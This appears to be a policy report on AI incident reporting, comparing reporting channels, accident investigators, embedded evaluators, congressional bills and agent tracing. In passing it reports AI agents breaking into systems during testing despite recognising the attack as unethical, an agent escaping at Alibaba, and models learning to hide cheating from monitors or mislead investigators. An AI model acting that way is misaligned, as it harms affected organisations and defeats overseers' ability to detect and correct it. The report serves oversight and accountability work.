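California and the European Union accept some reports about AI developers from outsiders, but mainly about disasters or violations of the law. In 2026, researchers, technology companies and members of Congress proposed ways to learn about less extreme failures and to have someone other than the developer examine them. The case for a new channel has four premises:

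1. Developers' own monitoring misses some serious failures.
2. Outsiders hold evidence about these failures that developers lack.
3. Without a dedicated channel, that evidence does not reach anyone able to act on it.
4. A channel is worth its cost.

### Objections to the four premises

Monitoring missed failures in 2026, but a developer could argue that this gap may close before a new institution is ready. Agents leave a written record of nearly everything they do, and OpenAI now uses software to read such records during training and testing. However, Sidhu and colleagues note that growing AI use produces more alerts for staff to check, which makes sensitive monitoring harder to sustain. Outsiders also need a way to check whether the gap has closed. Austin's cameras showed that Waymo's cars were still behaving wrongly around school buses after the company said it had fixed the problem.

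Outsiders' evidence often looks weaker than a developer's, but it can still fill gaps. Services Australia, for example, had not noticed the break-in at its Medicare portal, but Hugging Face's logs revealed an attack that OpenAI had overlooked in its own, fuller records. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) gives an example from the FAA's database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that other people had also filed.

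Evidence can reach the public without a dedicated channel. Hugging Face published an announcement, and the researchers who found the agents' posts on DseWiki published a report. But such evidence tends to come out late, and mostly when the finder has technical skill and an audience. DseWiki's moderator had no obvious person to tell, and might not have used a hotline for what looked like spam. A channel also doesn't guarantee action, as TWA found when it warned the FAA in 1970.

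Whether a reporting channel is worth having depends on its design. An office with 30 staff at $200,000 each would cost $6 million a year, which OpenAI was spending every 12 days to search old test records. The larger drawbacks are legal risk, exposed secrets and time wasted on weak reports. Some critics question the benefits. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* reports that the AI researcher Yann LeCun attributes recent incidents to engineering failures, not existential risks. His view is compatible with having a reporting system for AI, since aviation's systems exist largely to find engineering and procedural failures.

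### Five designs and GovAI's recommendations

The proposals differ in who receives the information and what that person or body can do with it.

| Design | Who receives the information | Who pays | Access | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reporting body | A body separate from the regulator | Government or members | Whatever reporters send | Nothing |
| Accident investigator | The investigator, then the public | Government | Records and staff, after a serious incident | Evidence, but probably not repairs |
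| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators; publication rules unsettled | The developer, or the evaluators' own funders | Comparable to an employee's | Nothing, unless a contract or law provides for it |
| Protected outside research | The developer, a regulator or the public | Researchers and their funders | Released products and public traces | A response, if the law sets a deadline |
| Agent tracing | Affected organisations and the developer | Mainly developers | The agent's origin, not its full records | Nothing by itself |

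In September 2026 GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, recommended combining several of these. Its brief, by Zaheed Kara, asks governments to:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways of attributing agents to their source;
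5. specify what data developers must preserve;
6. try out *safe harbours*, legal protections for companies that report early and candidly;
7. require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and share the lessons across the industry.

The recommendation to include training and evaluation addresses a gap in some earlier plans. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would create a legal reporting regime modelled on those of nuclear power and aviation, but only for incidents that occur after a model is deployed. That regime would not have covered most of the attack on Hugging Face, because the model that carried it out was still being tested.

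Investigations and safe harbours can conflict. Wei and Heim reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because companies won't volunteer their mistakes to a body that may fine them. They suggest governments may need a separate system for each purpose, as in US aviation.

### A confidential exchange: the SAFE proposal

On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members wrote it, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

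Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) sets out what members would report, including cases in which an AI system enters someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects this is unauthorised. Members would also report certain near misses. The AI system's belief that its target was simulated would not excuse members from reporting.

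| Deadline | What a SAFE member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible data exposure |
| 4 business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Give an update on repairs |

OpenAI had recorded the Medicare break-in by 12 August. If it had been a SAFE member and the reporting period had started that day, its first report would have been due on 18 August, more than three weeks before it emailed Services Australia. But SAFE would bind only its members, and OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them, according to Cybersecurity Dive, which reported the 72-hour deadline.

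Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's reporting system. He compared the *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools and can record what it does, to an aircraft's flight recorder. This combines two separate parts of aviation safety, since NASA collects reports from people and the NTSB examines flight recorders after accidents. Members of SAFE would preserve an agent's instructions, actions and permissions, which would give investigators a record similar to a flight recorder's. However, the draft focuses on reports from organisations, so it may not help an engineer whose employer prefers not to report.

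Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official who has reported a mistake of his own to NASA, points out another difference in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. NASA is a public body with no commercial stake in the reports, while the SAFE draft would make governments only "non-controlling observers". He wants public-interest institutions to help define the categories of incident, and lessons to be public by default even though the reports stay confidential. The Linux Foundation says SAFE would be neutral and no single company would control its findings. That would protect members from one another, but it might not protect outsiders if the members share an interest in keeping failures quiet.

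SAFE also lacks a safe harbour. An Nvidia security executive told Axios that there had been very little resistance and that people wanted to share, but he was describing the companies that had shown interest. A reader of Accascina's article doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies the immunity that encourages pilots to report. Accascina agreed, but said SAFE would at least provide a common record.

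Some developers already exchange warnings privately. Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that covers flaws that could compromise AI safety or security, unauthorised access to advanced models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The institute found the agreement's use in practice unclear. Rival developers may learn about a dangerous technique through such an agreement, but a wiki's owner or a government agency would not learn from it that an agent had entered their systems.

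### An accident investigator and the records it would need

An investigative body for AI, modelled on the NTSB, could establish what happened when a company's account is incomplete. It would need public funding and legal power to obtain records and interview staff. After the Hugging Face attack, it could have examined OpenAI's response, which the private reviewers' terms excluded.

Before that attack, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had proposed that the UK government collect reports of AI incidents and investigate the root causes of major ones. The 400 scientists who signed the open letter in October 2026 want an international body that sets containment standards and keeps a registry of significant incidents, which would eventually become public. The EU's AI Act does not require an independent investigation, but the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said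 the Act was already sufficient, according to The News International.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the evidence an investigator would need and divides the causes of incidents into system factors such as training, contextual factors such as an unsuitable task or a faulty tool, and errors in the agent's understanding or decisions. All three could have contributed to the Hugging Face attack. The agents' training may have encouraged them to seek a pass by any means, no model had ever solved many of their tasks, and they chose to go ahead although they recognised that the attack was unethical.

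To tell these causes apart, an investigator needs logs of the agent's activity, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the tools. Ezell and colleagues note that public incident databases usually lack sensitive records such as the agent's chain of thought. If a developer deletes these records before an investigator arrives, the cause may be impossible to establish, so GovAI's recommendation on preserving data matters as much as its recommendation on investigations.

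Even a complete record of an agent's text can be misleading. Ezell and colleagues cite a study which found that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could teach it to hide the cheating. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues more broadly that current training methods give models an incentive to mislead investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. An investigator would therefore want to compare the agent's text with records the agent could not alter, such as the victim's logs.

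### Evaluators inside the company

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consultancy Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises access comparable to an employee's, which would let evaluators watch training, follow release decisions and talk to staff. They could also report incidents. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators may see or how they should report it. OpenAI's chief executive has promised outside evaluators similar access.

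Evaluators with employee-level access could discover failures that nobody reports to a hotline. An evaluator working inside OpenAI in late May 2026 might have heard about the agents' message board within days, when no outsider knew enough to report it. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff may come to share their assumptions, including the assumption that strange behaviour is normal in a hacking test.

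The choice of Accenture also raised the question of commercial ties. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter setting minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the researchers want AI companies not to own or govern their evaluators. They also want evaluators to have no other significant business with those companies and to accept no payment that depends on their findings.

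Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reported that Accenture agreed with Anthropic in December 2025 to train 30,000 consultants to promote the use of Claude. Anthropic also announced a jointly funded centre inside Accenture to design products for clients. If Accenture's evaluators found a reason to delay a Claude model, its consultants might lose work. Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, so it would have much the same conflict if it evaluated OpenAI.

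Anthropic says that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will improve the tests. It is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent, but believes that pooled or government money should fund such evaluations in the long run. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the deal is not exclusive, so evaluators with fewer ties could check Accenture's conclusions.

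Anthropic is also discussing a role for METR, which would fund its own work. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

Who controls the text of an evaluation matters, as well as who pays for it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes METR's recent assessment of Claude Opus 5.5. METR worked without payment, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final version. The assessment covered the model's ability to speed up AI research, not whether it stayed within its instructions. To judge such a report, a reader needs to know who chose the question, who could delete passages and what the evaluators could not check. The letter's conditions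 on ownership and payment do not cover these points.

### Bills in Congress on disclosure and audits

Embedded evaluation remains voluntary. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, told Senate leaders in September that voluntary transparency goes only as far as companies allow. They asked for mandatory, independent audits and government safety standards.

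Several bills introduced in the House of Representatives in the summer of 2026 take different approaches to reporting. H.R. 9333 would define terms such as "accident", "hazard" and "security incident" and work toward federal incident reporting, starting with voluntary measures. Another bill, introduced on 25 June, would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Such a report could show the government that a model is good at hacking without revealing whether it had hacked anyone.

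The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, is broader. It would require independent audits and incident reporting, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The government would license competing private organisations to verify that developers had adequately reduced catastrophic risks, and could revoke the licence of any organisation whose work was inadequate. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this model and campaigns for it, says the bill needs to give the government more power to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

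CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that the company supports a bill that would make outside reviews compulsory. Support from a large developer makes a law more likely, but the bill would also replace differing state rules with uniform national ones. The groups that wrote to the Senate want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed.

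If verifiers compete and developers choose and pay them, developers may favour lenient ones. The threat of losing their licence deters verifiers from leniency only if the government can detect it. Audits of catastrophic risk may also miss smaller failures like those of 2026.

An auditor could instead test the developer's monitoring directly, as hospital auditors did with patient records. The auditor could add records of staged break-ins to the real ones and count how many the monitoring flagged. If it flagged 40 of 50, its capture rate for similar failures would be about 80%, although real failures might be harder to recognise. Simple random sampling would rarely work, because if one test run in 10,000 contained a serious break-in, a sample of 1,000 would have only about a 10% chance of including any.

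### Protection for outside researchers

Outside researchers can also test released models or search the internet for signs of misbehaving agents. In March 2024, more than 200 AI researchers asked developers for a safe harbour that would let them test models in good faith without risking a lawsuit or a banned account. According to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*, they also asked for direct channels for reporting flaws, so that researchers would not have to embarrass a company on social media to get its attention.

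This safe harbour differs from the one GovAI recommends, which would protect companies that report their own failures. It would have helped little with the 2026 break-ins, most of which involved tests that no outsider could see. The volunteers who found the wiki posts did not need permission to test OpenAI's products, but it would have helped them if OpenAI had been required to say whose agents these were and when it had found out.

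Legal protection for outside researchers would not cover employees who reveal confidential records, so employees need protection from their own confidentiality agreements. In June 2024, 13 current and former AI workers said in an open letter that these agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies responsible. Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter* reports that they wanted a way to raise concerns anonymously with the public and regulators. California has since protected some disclosures to regulators.

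Computer security has rules for reporting software flaws privately, giving the company time to repair them and then publishing the details. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that these rules suit AI agents badly, because there may be no flaw to patch when an agent misbehaves, and the misbehaviour may not recur in the same form. A deadline for repair may therefore be of little use, but a deadline for investigating and replying would still make sense.

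### The methane precedent

American environmental law offers a model for such a deadline. In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a rule on very large releases of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, from oil and gas sites. It applies to releases of at least 100 kilograms an hour and works in four steps:

1. An observer whom the EPA has certified detects a release with an approved method, such as a satellite or an aircraft, and notifies the agency within 15 days.
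2. The EPA checks that the notice is complete and accurate and sends it to the site's operator.
3. The operator starts an investigation within five days of receiving the notice.
4. The operator reports the results to the EPA within 15 days of receiving it.

An outsider's measurement thus creates a legal duty for the operator, but only after the agency has reviewed it. Certification and review also reduce the number of weak reports. In 2025, the EPA postponed the programme's start to 22 January 2027. On that timetable it was not operating in 2026, so it offers a precedent for writing such a rule but no evidence yet that one works.

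The UN Environment Programme runs a comparable alert system, but recipients have no duty to respond. It uses satellites to find large methane releases and tells governments and companies where they are. In 2024 it reported that about 1% of its alerts had received a response. A year later the figure was 12%. The increase is encouraging, but most alerts still went unanswered.

Alerts can get answers without a legal duty to reply. NASA received replies to 83% of the alerts it sent in its aviation system's first quarter, although it had no power to demand them. NASA was writing to people in one industry and one country, many of whom already worked with the FAA, whereas the UN sends its methane alerts to governments and companies around the world. AI developers are few and easy to contact, so they might answer more often than methane emitters even without a law. But their answers would be more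 sensitive, since a developer might have to admit to a break-in.

A similar rule for AI could let certified researchers send traces of agents to an agency, which would check them and forward them to the likely developer. Under the methane rule's deadlines, OpenAI would have had to begin investigating the wiki posts within five days of a notice and report within 15. Defining what triggers a notice would be harder than for methane, because a plume has a measurable rate and a location, usually near the equipment that released it, while a strange post on a website may have come from any developer's agent or from a person.

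### Tracing an agent to its developer

In the 2026 cases, people traced agents through accidental clues, such as a server name in Hugging Face's records and account names on DseWiki. Deliberately marking agents' traffic could be more reliable. A developer could send all its agents' internet traffic through a gateway that adds a digital signature. A website would check the signature against the developer's published key, then store the signature with the time of the visit. The gateway would keep the matching private key hidden from the agents, which might misuse it.

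Such signatures would help most with agents that use the internet with permission, like those that posted on DseWiki. An agent that escapes through an unexpected connection would bypass the gateway, so its traffic would carry no signature. Websites could not treat every unsigned visit as suspicious, because people's visits would also be unsigned.

Matching records after an incident can identify an agent even without a signature. A reader's comment on Accascina's article describes an escape by ROME, an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba. A cloud firewall detected unusual activity, and staff at first assumed it was an ordinary security incident. They traced it to their own agent by comparing the times in the firewall's records with those in the agent's training records.

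An independent body could organise such comparisons between companies. A victim would send it the times, network addresses and account names involved in an attack, and every developer would have to search its logs for them within a few days. If this scheme had existed when Hugging Face announced its break-in, OpenAI might have found the match in its logs without waiting for an unrelated alert. The scheme would depend on developers keeping records of outgoing connections and answering truthfully. It would require less disclosure than a full investigation, because most developers would only have to reply that they had found nothing.

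### Smaller developers and open models

Tracing and reporting rules aimed at a few large companies leave out many agents. In response to New York's RAISE Act, Matias and Zhang argue that the computing power used to train a model is a poor measure of an agent's risk. They recommend considering how independently an agent acts, where people use it and what tools it has. By early 2026, people had downloaded and deployed hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments.

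Developers of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, cannot see most incidents involving them. Matias and Zhang cite an experiment in which University of Toronto researchers showed that such models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads between devices. If a similar worm spread outside a laboratory, the model's developer would have no logs to search. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including companies that build or run products based on a model.

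This would increase coverage but also the burden on small companies. If 200,000 agent tools each produced one report a year, a regulator would receive about 550 a day. Matias and Zhang recommend infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper and common standards for describing incidents. A short standard form might be enough for most reports, and the duty to investigate could be limited to serious cases. Wei and Heim give pesticides as an example of wide coverage, where reports come from farm workers, doctors, poison control centres and others. They also note that when several systems collect reports, someone has to arrange for them to share information.

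### Liability, secrets and weak reports

Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) blames the risk of lawsuits for companies' reluctance to share incidents. He cites a March 2026 verdict in which a jury held Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending.

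McGregor advises companies to record incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This might get more failures repaired, but it could hide evidence that victims and investigators need. He advises governments to start with security incidents, where reporting is less controversial. This approach would probably cover the break-ins of 2026, but might leave out the false police tip.

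The FAA generally cannot use a pilot's report to NASA, but it can use other evidence of the same error. An AI safe harbour could offer a similar compromise by keeping a prompt report out of court while leaving the underlying logs available to courts and investigators. A company would benefit from reporting early but could not hide a record by attaching it to a report. The protection might still be too weak to attract companies, since the logs could be the most damaging evidence.

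Reports can also contain private data or a working method of attack. A central exchange that stored such material would attract hackers, so it might be safer for developers to keep the full transcripts and show them to investigators under supervision. Accascina accepts that SAFE would need to withhold some findings, but wants exceptions to be narrow, reviewable and limited in time. He would let the company concerned correct errors and point out specific dangers, but not decide alone whether publication was safe.

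An open channel would attract many mistaken reports. Suppose a reporting body received 10,000 reports a year, of which 100 described real failures. Reading each for half an hour would take 5,000 hours, or about three full-time staff. If the body forwarded all of them and each required a ten-hour search by a developer, the searches would take 100,000 hours, the work of nearly 60 people. A first check that forwarded only 300 reports, including 90 of the real ones, would reduce the developers' searches to 3,000 hours but miss ten real failures.

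The methane rule avoids most of this work by accepting notices only from certified observers, but a similar filter would have excluded DseWiki's moderator. A body could accept reports from anyone and apply the legal deadlines only to those that its staff or a certified researcher had checked. It could also keep rejected reports and search them when a similar one arrived. One odd wiki post is easy to dismiss as spam, but reports of the same text on five unrelated sites would justify asking developers to search their logs.
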